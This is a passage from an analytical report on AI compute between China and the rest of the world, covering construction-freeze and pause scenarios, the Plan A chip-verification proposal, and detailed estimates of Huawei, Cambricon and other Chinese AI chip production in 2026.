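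A construction freeze, which would hold the rest of the world at 72 gigawatts, is a much stronger measure. Factories outside China would still have work, because owners would keep replacing worn-out chips. If chips last six years, replacements would take 12 gigawatts of new chips a year, less than half of what the rest of the world installed in 2026. That would leave the factories with a lot of spare capacity, which they could use to supply a restart of construction or to make chips for China.

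If owners don't replace worn-out chips either, the stock outside China shrinks. At a loss of 15 to 20% a year, it falls from 72 gigawatts to between 8 and 14 after ten years. Even if China's chips wore out at the same rate and its output never rose above the 20 quality-adjusted gigawatts of 2029, it would end the decade with 7 to 11 times the compute of the rest of the world.

But 15 to 20% is probably too fast, because owners who couldn't buy better chips would have no reason to retire working ones. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta measured, 28 gigawatts would survive, and a tenfold lead would require China's output to grow about 21% a year instead of 41%. Dozens of countries also seem unlikely to let services they already use run down for a decade while China built more.

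Closing the chip factories outside China would shrink the stock in the same way, since there would be no replacements to buy, but it would be much harder to reverse. One of the commenters on AI 2040 who want both sides to destroy their factories guesses that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years. Closing only the factories outside China would give China the lead. Another commenter, who favours shutting down the chipmaking machines, concedes that this would be politically much harder than an AI shutdown because it would affect all computers.

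A war or blockade that ended Taiwanese production is the only case here in which nobody outside China chooses to stop. TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so most new capacity and most replacements would stop at the same time. The effect on the ratio depends on when production ended. If it ended in late 2026, the rest of the world would have 28 gigawatts left after ten years of failures, as in the case just described. If it ended in late 2028, the rest of the world would already have 170 gigawatts, of which 80 would survive to the end of 2036 with 9% of chips failing each year and no replacements. That is more than the 72 gigawatts it would have under a freeze starting in 2026.

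Other countries would also try to replace the lost factories. If factories elsewhere supplied 10 gigawatts a year from 2032, the rest of the world would have about 120 gigawatts by the end of 2036.

China would probably suffer in such a war too. Its AI chips have relied on TSMC-made dies and Korean memory, and its factories use foreign machines, all of which the United States and its allies would have strong reasons to withhold. If China captured TSMC's plants, it would need the same foreign suppliers to keep them running.

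The table compares these cases. China has 720 quality-adjusted gigawatts in every row, so only the behaviour of the rest of the world changes.

| What stops | Rest of the world at the end of 2036 (GW) | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 770 | 0.94 |
| Training, and construction halves from 2029 | 470 | 1.5 |
| Construction in the United States only | 222 | 3.2 |
| Construction everywhere outside China | 72 | 10 |
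| Construction and replacement, 9% of chips lost a year | 28 | 26 |
| Construction and replacement, 15–20% of chips lost a year | 8–14 | 51–93 |
| Taiwanese production from the end of 2028, with no substitute | 80 | 9 |
| Taiwanese production from the end of 2028, with 10 GW a year from elsewhere after 2031 | 122 | 5.9 |

The row for the United States assumes that the other countries add 15 gigawatts a year between them.

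### What stopped in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested the premise. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training that year, yet spending on data centres rose. The Carnegie Endowment put 2026 spending on compute clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of the country's economic output, and worldwide spending on data centres at almost $1 trillion. The pauses probably made so little difference partly because most of the hardware belongs to a few cloud companies, which have customers other than the laboratories.

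According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the US government also temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism, and allowed it back once Anthropic promised extra safeguards. Such a ban takes a product off the market but doesn't shut down the chips.

Texas came closer to restricting construction when it paused grid approvals for data centres. The pause covers only one state, and it delays projects awaiting a connection without closing sites that already have one. Developers can also build elsewhere, and Carnegie notes that Gulf states are offering them energy and capital. Capacity built in the Gulf instead of Texas doesn't change the ratio of China's compute to the rest of the world's.

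Local opposition to data centres extends well beyond Texas. The campaign group Food & Water Watch, in *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China*, calls this opposition organic and dismisses the race with China as a scare tactic. If many states followed Texas, the United States would add compute more slowly and its share would fall. China would gain on the United States, but would gain less on the rest of the world combined.

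President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, and American policy has for years aimed at a larger lead. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a two-part strategy in which export controls limit China's compute while industrial policy and foreign partnerships widen the gap. The November 2026 move to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips fits this description.

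A later change of mind is still possible. Even in the AI 2040 scenario, the agreement stays outside mainstream politics until 2028 or 2029, when an alarmed government takes it up. But a tenfold lead becomes harder to reach the later a freeze starts.

### What a freeze takes for granted

In the construction-freeze calculation, every country outside China stops building at the same time, but about 18% of the world's AI compute is in neither China nor the United States. Suppose only the United States stopped building and the others added 15 gigawatts a year, about a fifth of what the world outside China adds in the example. The rest of the world would then have 222 gigawatts at the end of 2036, and the ratio would be 3.2.

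The others would probably add more than that, because American companies would have a strong reason to build abroad and Nvidia would need new customers. Similarly, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union would bring their own interests and leverage to international agreements, and would bargain over exemptions, security guarantees and access to technology.

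Other governments would also have to keep to the freeze while watching China build data centres on an enormous scale. In the example, China passes the frozen total early in 2031 and needs almost six more years to reach ten times that total. If the other governments gave up the freeze at the end of 2031, took a year to restart and then added 75 gigawatts a year, they would have 372 gigawatts by the end of 2036. China's lead would then be 1.9 to one, or 3.2 to one if they added half as much each year.

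How fast they could restart is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, which looked at what the United States could build with government backing, found that the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity newly planned for 2027 could power a single 7.4-gigawatt cluster, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to move orders to the front of the queue. Chip supply, however, would depend on how much factory capacity had survived years of low orders, so a freeze that kept factories busy making replacements would be easier to undo than one that closed them.

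China might not keep building at full speed once its rivals had stopped. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology to boost many sectors of the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Friedman adds that the Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its security. Both motives would outlast an American pause, so some Chinese expansion looks likely. But self-reliance requires only enough chips for China's own needs, and neither motive requires ten times the compute of the rest of the world. To get that far, China would need either enormous domestic demand for AI or a deliberate decision to dominate.

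Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. His argument is about models, and slower progress in models would weaken the case for more hardware only if demand depends on models improving. Demand for cheap AI at today's level could still fill a great many data centres.

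The example's assumption about exports, by contrast, lowers China's total. It gives China few foreign chips after 2029, but a freeze would leave manufacturers outside China looking for buyers. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated, on generous assumptions about Huawei, that the company's output would equal 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. By that estimate, selling China 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output would provide as much computing power as all the chips Huawei made that year.

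Larger chip sales to China could replace most of the growth in its own production. Suppose that factories outside China keep making 75 gigawatts of chips a year from 2029, with 12 used for replacements outside China and the other 63 sold to China. By the end of 2036, China would have received about 500 gigawatts. Even if its own factories' output stayed flat after 2029, its total would be about 680 quality-adjusted gigawatts, or 9.4 times the frozen stock. Export controls therefore matter about as much as the freeze does. A government that froze construction at home but let Nvidia sell freely to China would give China most of the compute it needed for a tenfold lead.

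Chip sales to China already affect the balance of compute. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which the United States adds 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much if smuggling continues at its usual rate. Allowing sales of better chips would cut that ratio to about two to one, and in one scenario China would add more than the United States. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found that H200 sales help Chinese firms train advanced models in the short term and do not appear to slow China's drive to make its own chips.

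Smuggling would be harder to stop under a freeze, because sellers would not have enough legal customers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as Elon Musk's company xAI had at the time. According to Alexander, the American agency that polices these exports has a budget of about $50 million a year to do so.

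China's chip factories need foreign machines and spare parts. The US House Select Committee on the CCP found that China is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that gaps in the rules on servicing let its factories maintain restricted machines. A freeze would leave the equipment makers more dependent on Chinese orders, and they would lobby to keep those orders. If chip factories outside China closed, some equipment makers might fail, and China would then lose their parts and engineers.

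### The dispute over unilateral and mutual pauses

The gigawatt example gives some support to the opponents' main fear, that China would build chip factories during a pause and leave the West with a smaller lead when the agreement broke. Without any freeze, the rest of the world has about 14 times China's compute at the end of 2028 and just over twice as much at the end of 2033. If laboratories everywhere stopped training for those five years while construction continued, most of the Western advantage would be gone when they resumed.

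The American lead would shrink in the same way without a pause if China's output grew as fast as the example assumes. The pause would only prevent American laboratories from using their advantage while it was large. How much the United States would lose therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast China is catching up. Alexander reports that China expects to need ten years to catch up in chip production, so the United States would lose little of its lead in a pause of one or two years but could lose most of it in a pause of ten.

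His readers also argued about trust. One contrasted the open American system with the closed Chinese one, and concluded that some of the people shaping the American side of any talks would be working for the Chinese Communist Party. Others expected American military or intelligence agencies to cheat as well, and could easily imagine both governments deliberately negotiating weak monitoring so that each could continue in secret. Someone replied that even such a treaty would help by removing the commercial profits that drive the race. The counterargument was that safety researchers would then be studying old public models while governments secretly built newer ones. That seems a serious objection to a treaty with poor inspections, but less so to one with good inspections.

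Supporters of a pause reply that opponents are attacking a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone proposes. The campaign group Pause AI mainly wants an international treaty and says China must sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, writes that no country should stop alone and fall behind. David Krueger, a speaker at pause protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else.

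Some readers doubted that this settles the matter. One asked what supporters would do if China refused, and guessed that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would want to stop anyway. Kokotajlo now favors a middle ground between a unilateral and a mutual pause. He thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One rule he suggests would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. This would slow American research but leave the stock of American chips the same, so it would have no direct effect on the compute ratio.

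The Institute for Progress wants to extend the American lead while preparing for an agreement. It recommends that Congress secure enough electricity and make sure companies can build data centres. It also recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability, and that it prepare verification measures.

### How Plan A would track and limit chips

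Plan A, from AI 2040, is the most detailed proposal for a mutual limit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and put all chips in data centres that both sides could audit.

Controlling new chips would be easier than finding existing ones, because few companies design or make them. Nvidia and Huawei design AI chips, and TSMC, Intel and China's SMIC are among the handful of manufacturers. The US and Chinese governments would order these companies to supply only licensed customers, and inspectors in the factories would check that they did. Most existing chips sit in data centres that draw as much electricity as a power station produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records. By one estimate, they could find 98.5% of all existing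 chips.

Buyers would have to register, accept inspections and get permission before reselling. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government would be able to halt the chips remotely through cryptographic software, and would rely on cruder kill switches until that software was ready. Alexander compares the burden on the industry to that of making controlled medicines such as Xanax. He also points out that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to check the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of its rules for selling certain chips to China.

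Under Plan A, total compute would keep growing. Kokotajlo's scenario limits economic growth to one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade system for compute, in which countries hold tradable allowances. To illustrate the danger of uneven growth, Alexander supposes that the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to China's. A tenfold Chinese lead in compute would come from the same kind of compounding, but in China's favor. If both sides' compute grew at the same capped rate, the ratio would stay where it was when they signed.

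Kokotajlo worries that if the deal broke down after years of growth, the race would restart with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before and run much faster, so the plan would give each side the means to destroy the other's new data centres. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States might build its new sites in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed or a world war. If this worked, both countries would be left with roughly the chips they had at the start, and the United States would regain its lead.

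However, destroying chips would leave the factories that make them intact, so a country that had built more factories during the agreement could replace its losses sooner. Joint control of the chip supply reduces this risk only if it also limits factory capacity.

Hidden chips are a smaller threat to the compute ratio. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret Chinese project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. A commenter asked why such a project would need more than ten years for work that the leading companies were about to finish in one. The AI Futures Project answered that compute drives progress and that the companies would have vastly more of it. The hidden chips would also wear out and be hard to replace.

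One suggestion was that China could secretly train AI on its citizens' phones through the messaging app WeChat. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, more than even the Chinese government could use unnoticed. But the threat from hidden chips would grow over time, because better algorithms and hardware would let a secret project do more with the same number of chips. Counting chips would no longer be enough once a university-sized cluster could train a dangerous model.

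Friedman's objections are mostly political. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing, however, would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. He also points out that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as behind schedule or not started, yet the scenario has nearly all of the world's chips accounted for in about three years. He would begin with narrower obligations and limited inspections.

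The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15% chance, while the range is 5 to 20% in the summary of Kokotajlo's interview. The project also estimates a chance of about 48% that Plan A would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. With failure that likely, the plan to destroy the new data centres matters a lot, and Friedman thinks it could make a crisis worse. Each side would own valuable sites that the other could wreck, and in a false alarm either might strike or seize them first.

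## How many AI chips China makes now

Chinese companies will probably make a little over 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei makes most of these, and about two-fifths of its output still depends on dies or memory from abroad. By comparison, in the gigawatt example China adds the equivalent of about 30 million H100s in 2029, and the freeze case assumes that its factories expand from that level.

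Chinese companies don't publish how many AI chips they make, so analysts estimate the number either from the capacity of the chip factories or by counting the chips that reach customers. The two methods currently give very different results.

### Working from wafers to chips

Factories print many copies of a die on a disc of silicon called a wafer. AI chips need advanced wafers, which factories process at the 7-nanometre class or finer. The number of finished chips is then

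chips a month = *W* × *s* × *N* × *y* × *p* / *d*

where *W* is the number of advanced wafers a month, *s* the share of them used for AI chips, *N* the number of dies that fit on a wafer, *y* the yield (the share of dies that work), *p* the share of chips that survive packaging, and *d* the number of dies in a finished chip. Memory sets a cap on this number, equal to the monthly memory supply times *p*, divided by the memory in each chip.

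SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated that SMIC, which makes Huawei's dies, would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. In its baseline scenario, Huawei's Ascend AI chips needed at most 20,000 of them, or a third. The newest Ascend chip, the 950, for example, contains two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of that size.

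Yield is harder to pin down. Blablová and Rahman cite reports of less than 50% at SMIC, while Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* gives about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another SMIC customer. Some of this difference comes from die size. A single defect can ruin a die, so yield falls exponentially as the area grows. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip: if 70% of dies work at 137 square millimetres, only 12% would work at 800. The same density of defects gives a yield of 35% at 400 square millimetres. With Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of chips survive packaging, the result is

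60,000 × 1/3 × 143 × 0.35 × 0.8 / 2 ≈ 400,000 chips a month

or 4.8 million a year. A yield of 20% would give 2.7 million and a yield of 50% would give 6.9 million. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, so the example overshoots by a factor of four or five.

Timing explains some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites JP Morgan's estimate that turning a wafer into finished Ascend chips takes about eight months, compared with three for similar chips at TSMC. Most of the chips Huawei finishes in 2026 therefore started as wafers in 2025, when China made about 30,000 advanced wafers a month, according to UDN. Using that figure halves the result to 2.4 million, which is still more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

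Memory probably accounts for most of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000 Ascend 950s in 2026. Huawei avoids that limit by making one version, the 950PR, with slower memory that seems to resemble LPDDR, a cheaper type. Epoch AI infers this partly from a purported photograph of the chip, in which the memory is too far from the dies to be HBM.

The formula implies that, at a yield of 35%, Huawei would need only about 4,500 wafers a month to make 1.07 million Ascend 950s. While memory is this scarce, a forecast based on wafers alone can overstate China's output several times over.

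### Huawei's shipments

Shipments are a better guide to production, because few of Huawei's chips are likely to sit unsold. According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), the company admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei made in 2024 differ by a factor of 2.5. Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs. SemiAnalysis estimated 507,000 Ascends of all kinds, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The lower figure covers only one model, but that may not explain the whole gap.

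Blablová and Rahman reported a target of 400,000 Huawei chips for 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed 800,000, a deliberately aggressive figure that was double the highest public estimate. That was about right. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, Epoch AI estimates 800,000, and the Chinese news site Guancha gives 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Low estimates of Huawei's output have therefore been wrong before, although much of the 2025 total came from stockpiled parts.

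Dies and chips are easy to confuse in reports of China's AI chip output because one chip can contain several dies. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned 1.6 million dies for 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The plan included about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip that was then supposed to have four. Together they account for all 1.6 million dies but only about 700,000 chips. The 1.6 million also included dies that Huawei already had in stock, according to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*.

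UDN reports that by July 2026, the Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to ship about 1.5 million AI chips that year, including about 750,000 Ascend 950s. That would be twice as many chips as in 2025. Epoch AI also arrives at 1.5 million by adding up Huawei's likely sources of memory, but half of that comes from a reported target of 750,000 for the 950PR, so the two figures aren't fully independent.

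Shipments in the first half of 2026 are consistent with the plan. The market-research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped from January to June, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 60% more in the second half than in the first. It seems to have managed a similar rise in 2025, when IDC counted just over 300,000 chips in the first half and the full-year total was near 800,000. No final count for 2026 is available yet.

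Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 super-nodes of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. A super-node is a group of chips that work as one system. If each has 384 chips, like Huawei's CloudMatrix, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, well above this minimum, that Huawei had built 610,000 by the end of 2025.

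### Cambricon, Hygon and the rest

Several smaller Chinese makers together ship about as many chips as Huawei. The table shows Guancha's figures for 2025 and IDC's for the first half of 2026. The 2026 figures for the smaller companies are calculated from IDC's rounded market shares.

| Company | Chips shipped in China, 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,200,000 | 678,000 |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
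| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | about 60,000 |
| Others, including AMD | 408,000 | about 380,000 |
| Total | 4,000,000 | 2,008,000 |

Cambricon is growing quickly but is far behind its plan. Bloomberg reported that the company aimed for about 500,000 chips in 2026, and after the first half it was still about 400,000 short. It also competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

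The latest full-year forecast is much higher. On 18 November, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* in Global Times cited a forecast by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce of 5 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 83% from 2025. If that means Chinese-made chips, it is hard to reconcile with IDC's count, in which companies other than Nvidia shipped about 1.33 million in the first half. They would need to ship almost three times as many in the second half. TrendForce may be counting a wider range of chips.

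Huawei shipped about half of all Chinese AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes that it accounts for about 80% of the compute China produces. Both figures can be right only if the other companies' chips are, on average, about a quarter as powerful as Huawei's. Huawei's production in 2026 is estimated at 880,000 H100-equivalents. If that is also 80% of the total, all Chinese makers together would produce about 1.1 million.

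### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

The speed gap between a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip depends on the number format. AI chips can do arithmetic on numbers stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes the results less precise but allows more calculations per second, and Nvidia's chips have gained more speed from this than Huawei's. The table uses maximum rated speeds from Epoch AI and Blablová and Rahman.

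| Comparison | Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C and B300 | 16-bit petaflops | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.3 times |
| Ascend 950 and H100 | 8-bit petaflops | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 times |
| Ascend 950 and B300 | 4-bit petaflops | 2.0 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| Ascend 950 and Rubin | 4-bit petaflops | 2.0 | 35 | 17.5 times |
| Ascend 950DT and B300 | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 8.0 | 2 times |
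| Ascend 950DT and Rubin | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 4.0 | 22 | 5.5 times |

The B300, the most powerful Blackwell chip, is more than five times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Huawei's 950 is only twice as fast in 4-bit as in 8-bit, so it falls further behind when customers use 4-bit arithmetic.

Huawei's 950PR and 950DT chips use the same dies but different memory. The PR has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the bandwidth of the older 910C. Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, because arithmetic matters more than bandwidth there. The DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has up to 144 gigabytes of much faster memory. It is better suited to generating the answer, which requires the chip to repeatedly read the model from memory.

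Some comparisons that favour Huawei seem to mix number formats. Tom's Hardware puts the 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in performance. The 950PR does 2 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic and 1 petaflop in 8-bit. The H100 does about 2 petaflops in 8-bit and doesn't support the 4-bit format natively. The Wall Street Journal says Nvidia's best chips have about four times the computing power of Huawei's, which is less than the 4-bit gap in the table and may refer to another format.

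These figures are all ratings rather than measured performance, and Huawei's chips probably fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, because Nvidia's software is more mature. The 910C has 76% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, but Blablová and Rahman report that it reached about 60% of the H100's performance in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not finish the run, even with Huawei's engineers present, and went back to Nvidia's chips. Chinese developers are now doing more of the work of adapting models to Huawei's chips. For example, DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Ascend.

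### Output in H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Each Nvidia chip counts as 3.9 H100s on average, and each Huawei chip as 0.6. Nvidia's total would therefore be 23 million H100-equivalents, about 26 times Huawei's 880,000. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei's total would be at most 6% of Nvidia's.

Google's output is less well documented, but Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the two companies' joint chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei makes in the whole year.

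Huawei's total depends on how Epoch AI rates the 910C, which has no native support for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI compares the chip's 16-bit speed with the H100's and counts it as 0.76 of an H100. The newer 950 counts as 0.5, so Huawei could double its shipments without doubling its compute. A strict 8-bit comparison would halve the 910C's rating and lower Huawei's 2026 total to about 700,000 H100 equivalents.

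Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. The 1.5 million chips have about as much as 1.2 million H100s, which would be 5 or 6% of Nvidia's total bandwidth.

### TSMC dies and stockpiled memory

Through 2025, Huawei used TSMC dies in many of its AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's stock of these dies at 2.9 million, enough for 800,000 single-die 910Bs and 1.05 million two-die 910Cs. By SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in 2024 and 2025. Even if all of them had been 910Cs, they would have contained only 2.6 million dies, so the stock could have covered both years without any dies from SMIC, leaving aside packaging losses. SMIC did make some dies, but the rise in shipments up to 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

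The memory was foreign too. A teardown of a 910C found HBM from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix as well as TSMC dies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM, each holding 16 gigabytes, before export controls took effect. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes.

By the end of 2025, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes of the stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including packaging losses, to make 300,000 910B and 610,000 910C chips. The remaining 45 million gigabytes or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. In Epoch AI's model, using smuggled HBM in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, which brings the 2026 total to 430,000.

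The amount of smuggled HBM is the least certain input. Epoch AI estimated it from the unusually high revenue of two distributors of Samsung memory that allegedly smuggle HBM to China. It assumed that this revenue came from HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, and it calls the result highly speculative.

The next table breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the parts come from. The unit counts are Epoch AI's median estimates, and the last column shows each count multiplied by the chip's rating.

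| Chip | Dies | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | SMIC | Chinese, probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 950DT | SMIC | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | SMIC | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 910C | Many from TSMC | Foreign HBM, mostly stockpiled | 430,000 | 330,000 |

On these estimates, chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese memory provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of Nvidia's output. Three-quarters of that comes from the 950PR, the version with the slow memory.

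The split between Ascend 950s and older models is uncertain. If only 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips are Ascend 950s, as the Wall Street Journal reported, the other 750,000 would presumably be older models. At 128 gigabytes each, those older chips would need far more foreign HBM than Epoch AI thinks Huawei has left.

Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026, so any forecast depends heavily on its starting point. Chinese output would have to triple every year to grow from 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 30 million in 2029. Without Huawei's foreign-dependent chips, the starting point is about 700,000 at most, and output would have to multiply by about 3.5 every year to reach the same level.

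### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Erich Grunewald, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, forecast that China would acquire compute equivalent to 320,000 B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 16-bit speed of an H100, so this is about 800,000 H100-equivalents. He expected about 60% of this compute to come from legally imported H200s, about 25% from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends with dies made abroad.

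For Ascends made by SMIC, he gave a central estimate of about 40,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% range of 25,000 to 200,000. A quarter of his total would be 80,000, which may be higher because the range is so lopsided that its average is well above the central estimate. He expected China to have plenty of dies but too little HBM to turn them all into finished chips.

He was right about the HBM, since Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is equivalent to about 48,000 B300s, close to his central estimate. But Huawei also made 750,000 chips that didn't need HBM. Adding those and the 80,000 chips with smuggled HBM brings the total for SMIC-made Ascends to about 215,000 B300-equivalents, just above the top of his range. The total is about 160,000 in 4-bit arithmetic, where the B300 is relatively stronger, which is within his range.

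His forecast for imports was less accurate. It implied about 480,000 H200s, but in May Tom's Hardware reported that none had shipped yet because Washington required Chinese buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad.

Nvidia's sales picked up before it stopped shipping in November. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. At $20,000 each, half the rough price of a B300, that would be 120,000 chips, a quarter of the forecast. Nvidia assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its outlook for the following quarter, according to Global Times' *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*.

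His forecast of the total may still have been close, because Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents alone slightly exceed the 800,000 he expected from all sources. If Beijing had let in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, his import forecast would have been too low. So a one-year forecast of Chinese compute depended heavily on government decisions.

### Why revenue and market share mislead

News reports often measure China's progress by Chinese companies' share of the domestic market, but estimates of that share in 2026 vary widely. IDC gives Nvidia 34% of the chips shipped in the first half. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports TrendForce's June forecast that all foreign suppliers would have 21% of the AI server market for the year. By August, TrendForce expected them to have about 10% of high-end chip sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,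 said in May that his company's share was zero.

Huang probably meant official sales of AI chips. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether it included smuggled ones. The 678,000 chips would be equivalent to about 100,000 H100s if they were all H20s, or 1.7 million if they were all B300s. The higher figure is more than all Chinese makers are likely to produce in the whole year.

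Huawei's market share can also rise without an increase in its chip production. Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have 55 to 60% of the market in 2026 if H200 sales were banned and 45 to 48% if they were allowed, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Huawei's share would be higher with a ban, even though China may well have less compute overall.

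Revenue estimates are hard to reconcile with shipment figures. Bernstein estimated that Huawei and Nvidia each earned about $8.2 billion from AI chips in China in 2025. Dividing that by Guancha's shipment figures gives about $10,000 per Huawei chip and $3,700 per Nvidia chip. The Nvidia price is implausibly low for data-centre AI chips, so the two sources are probably counting different products.

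Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. That 60% growth is slower than the rough doubling of its shipments, even though the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by 20%. $12 billion divided by 1.5 million chips is $8,000 per chip, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. The revenue may exclude chips Huawei keeps for its own cloud business. In 2025 it set aside about 100,000 910Cs for that business and possibly some state-linked projects.

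Even accurate revenue figures would overstate China's share of compute, because Chinese chips provide less computing power per dollar. At Epoch AI's rough prices, Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT. Global Times cites an estimate that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026. If the same gap held between all Chinese and foreign chips, China's share of the computing power would be about 2%.

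## What limits the growth of Chinese chip output

To make many more AI chips, Chinese factories need machines that print fine circuits, high-bandwidth memory to go with the processors, and a steady supply of other tools and spare parts, many of them foreign. Memory is the tightest limit today, at least for Huawei. Later in the decade, China's older printing technology will probably limit output more than memory does, because it produces fewer working transistors per wafer.

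### Printing circuits without EUV

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and other machines then etch the pattern into the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and export controls stop it from selling them to China.

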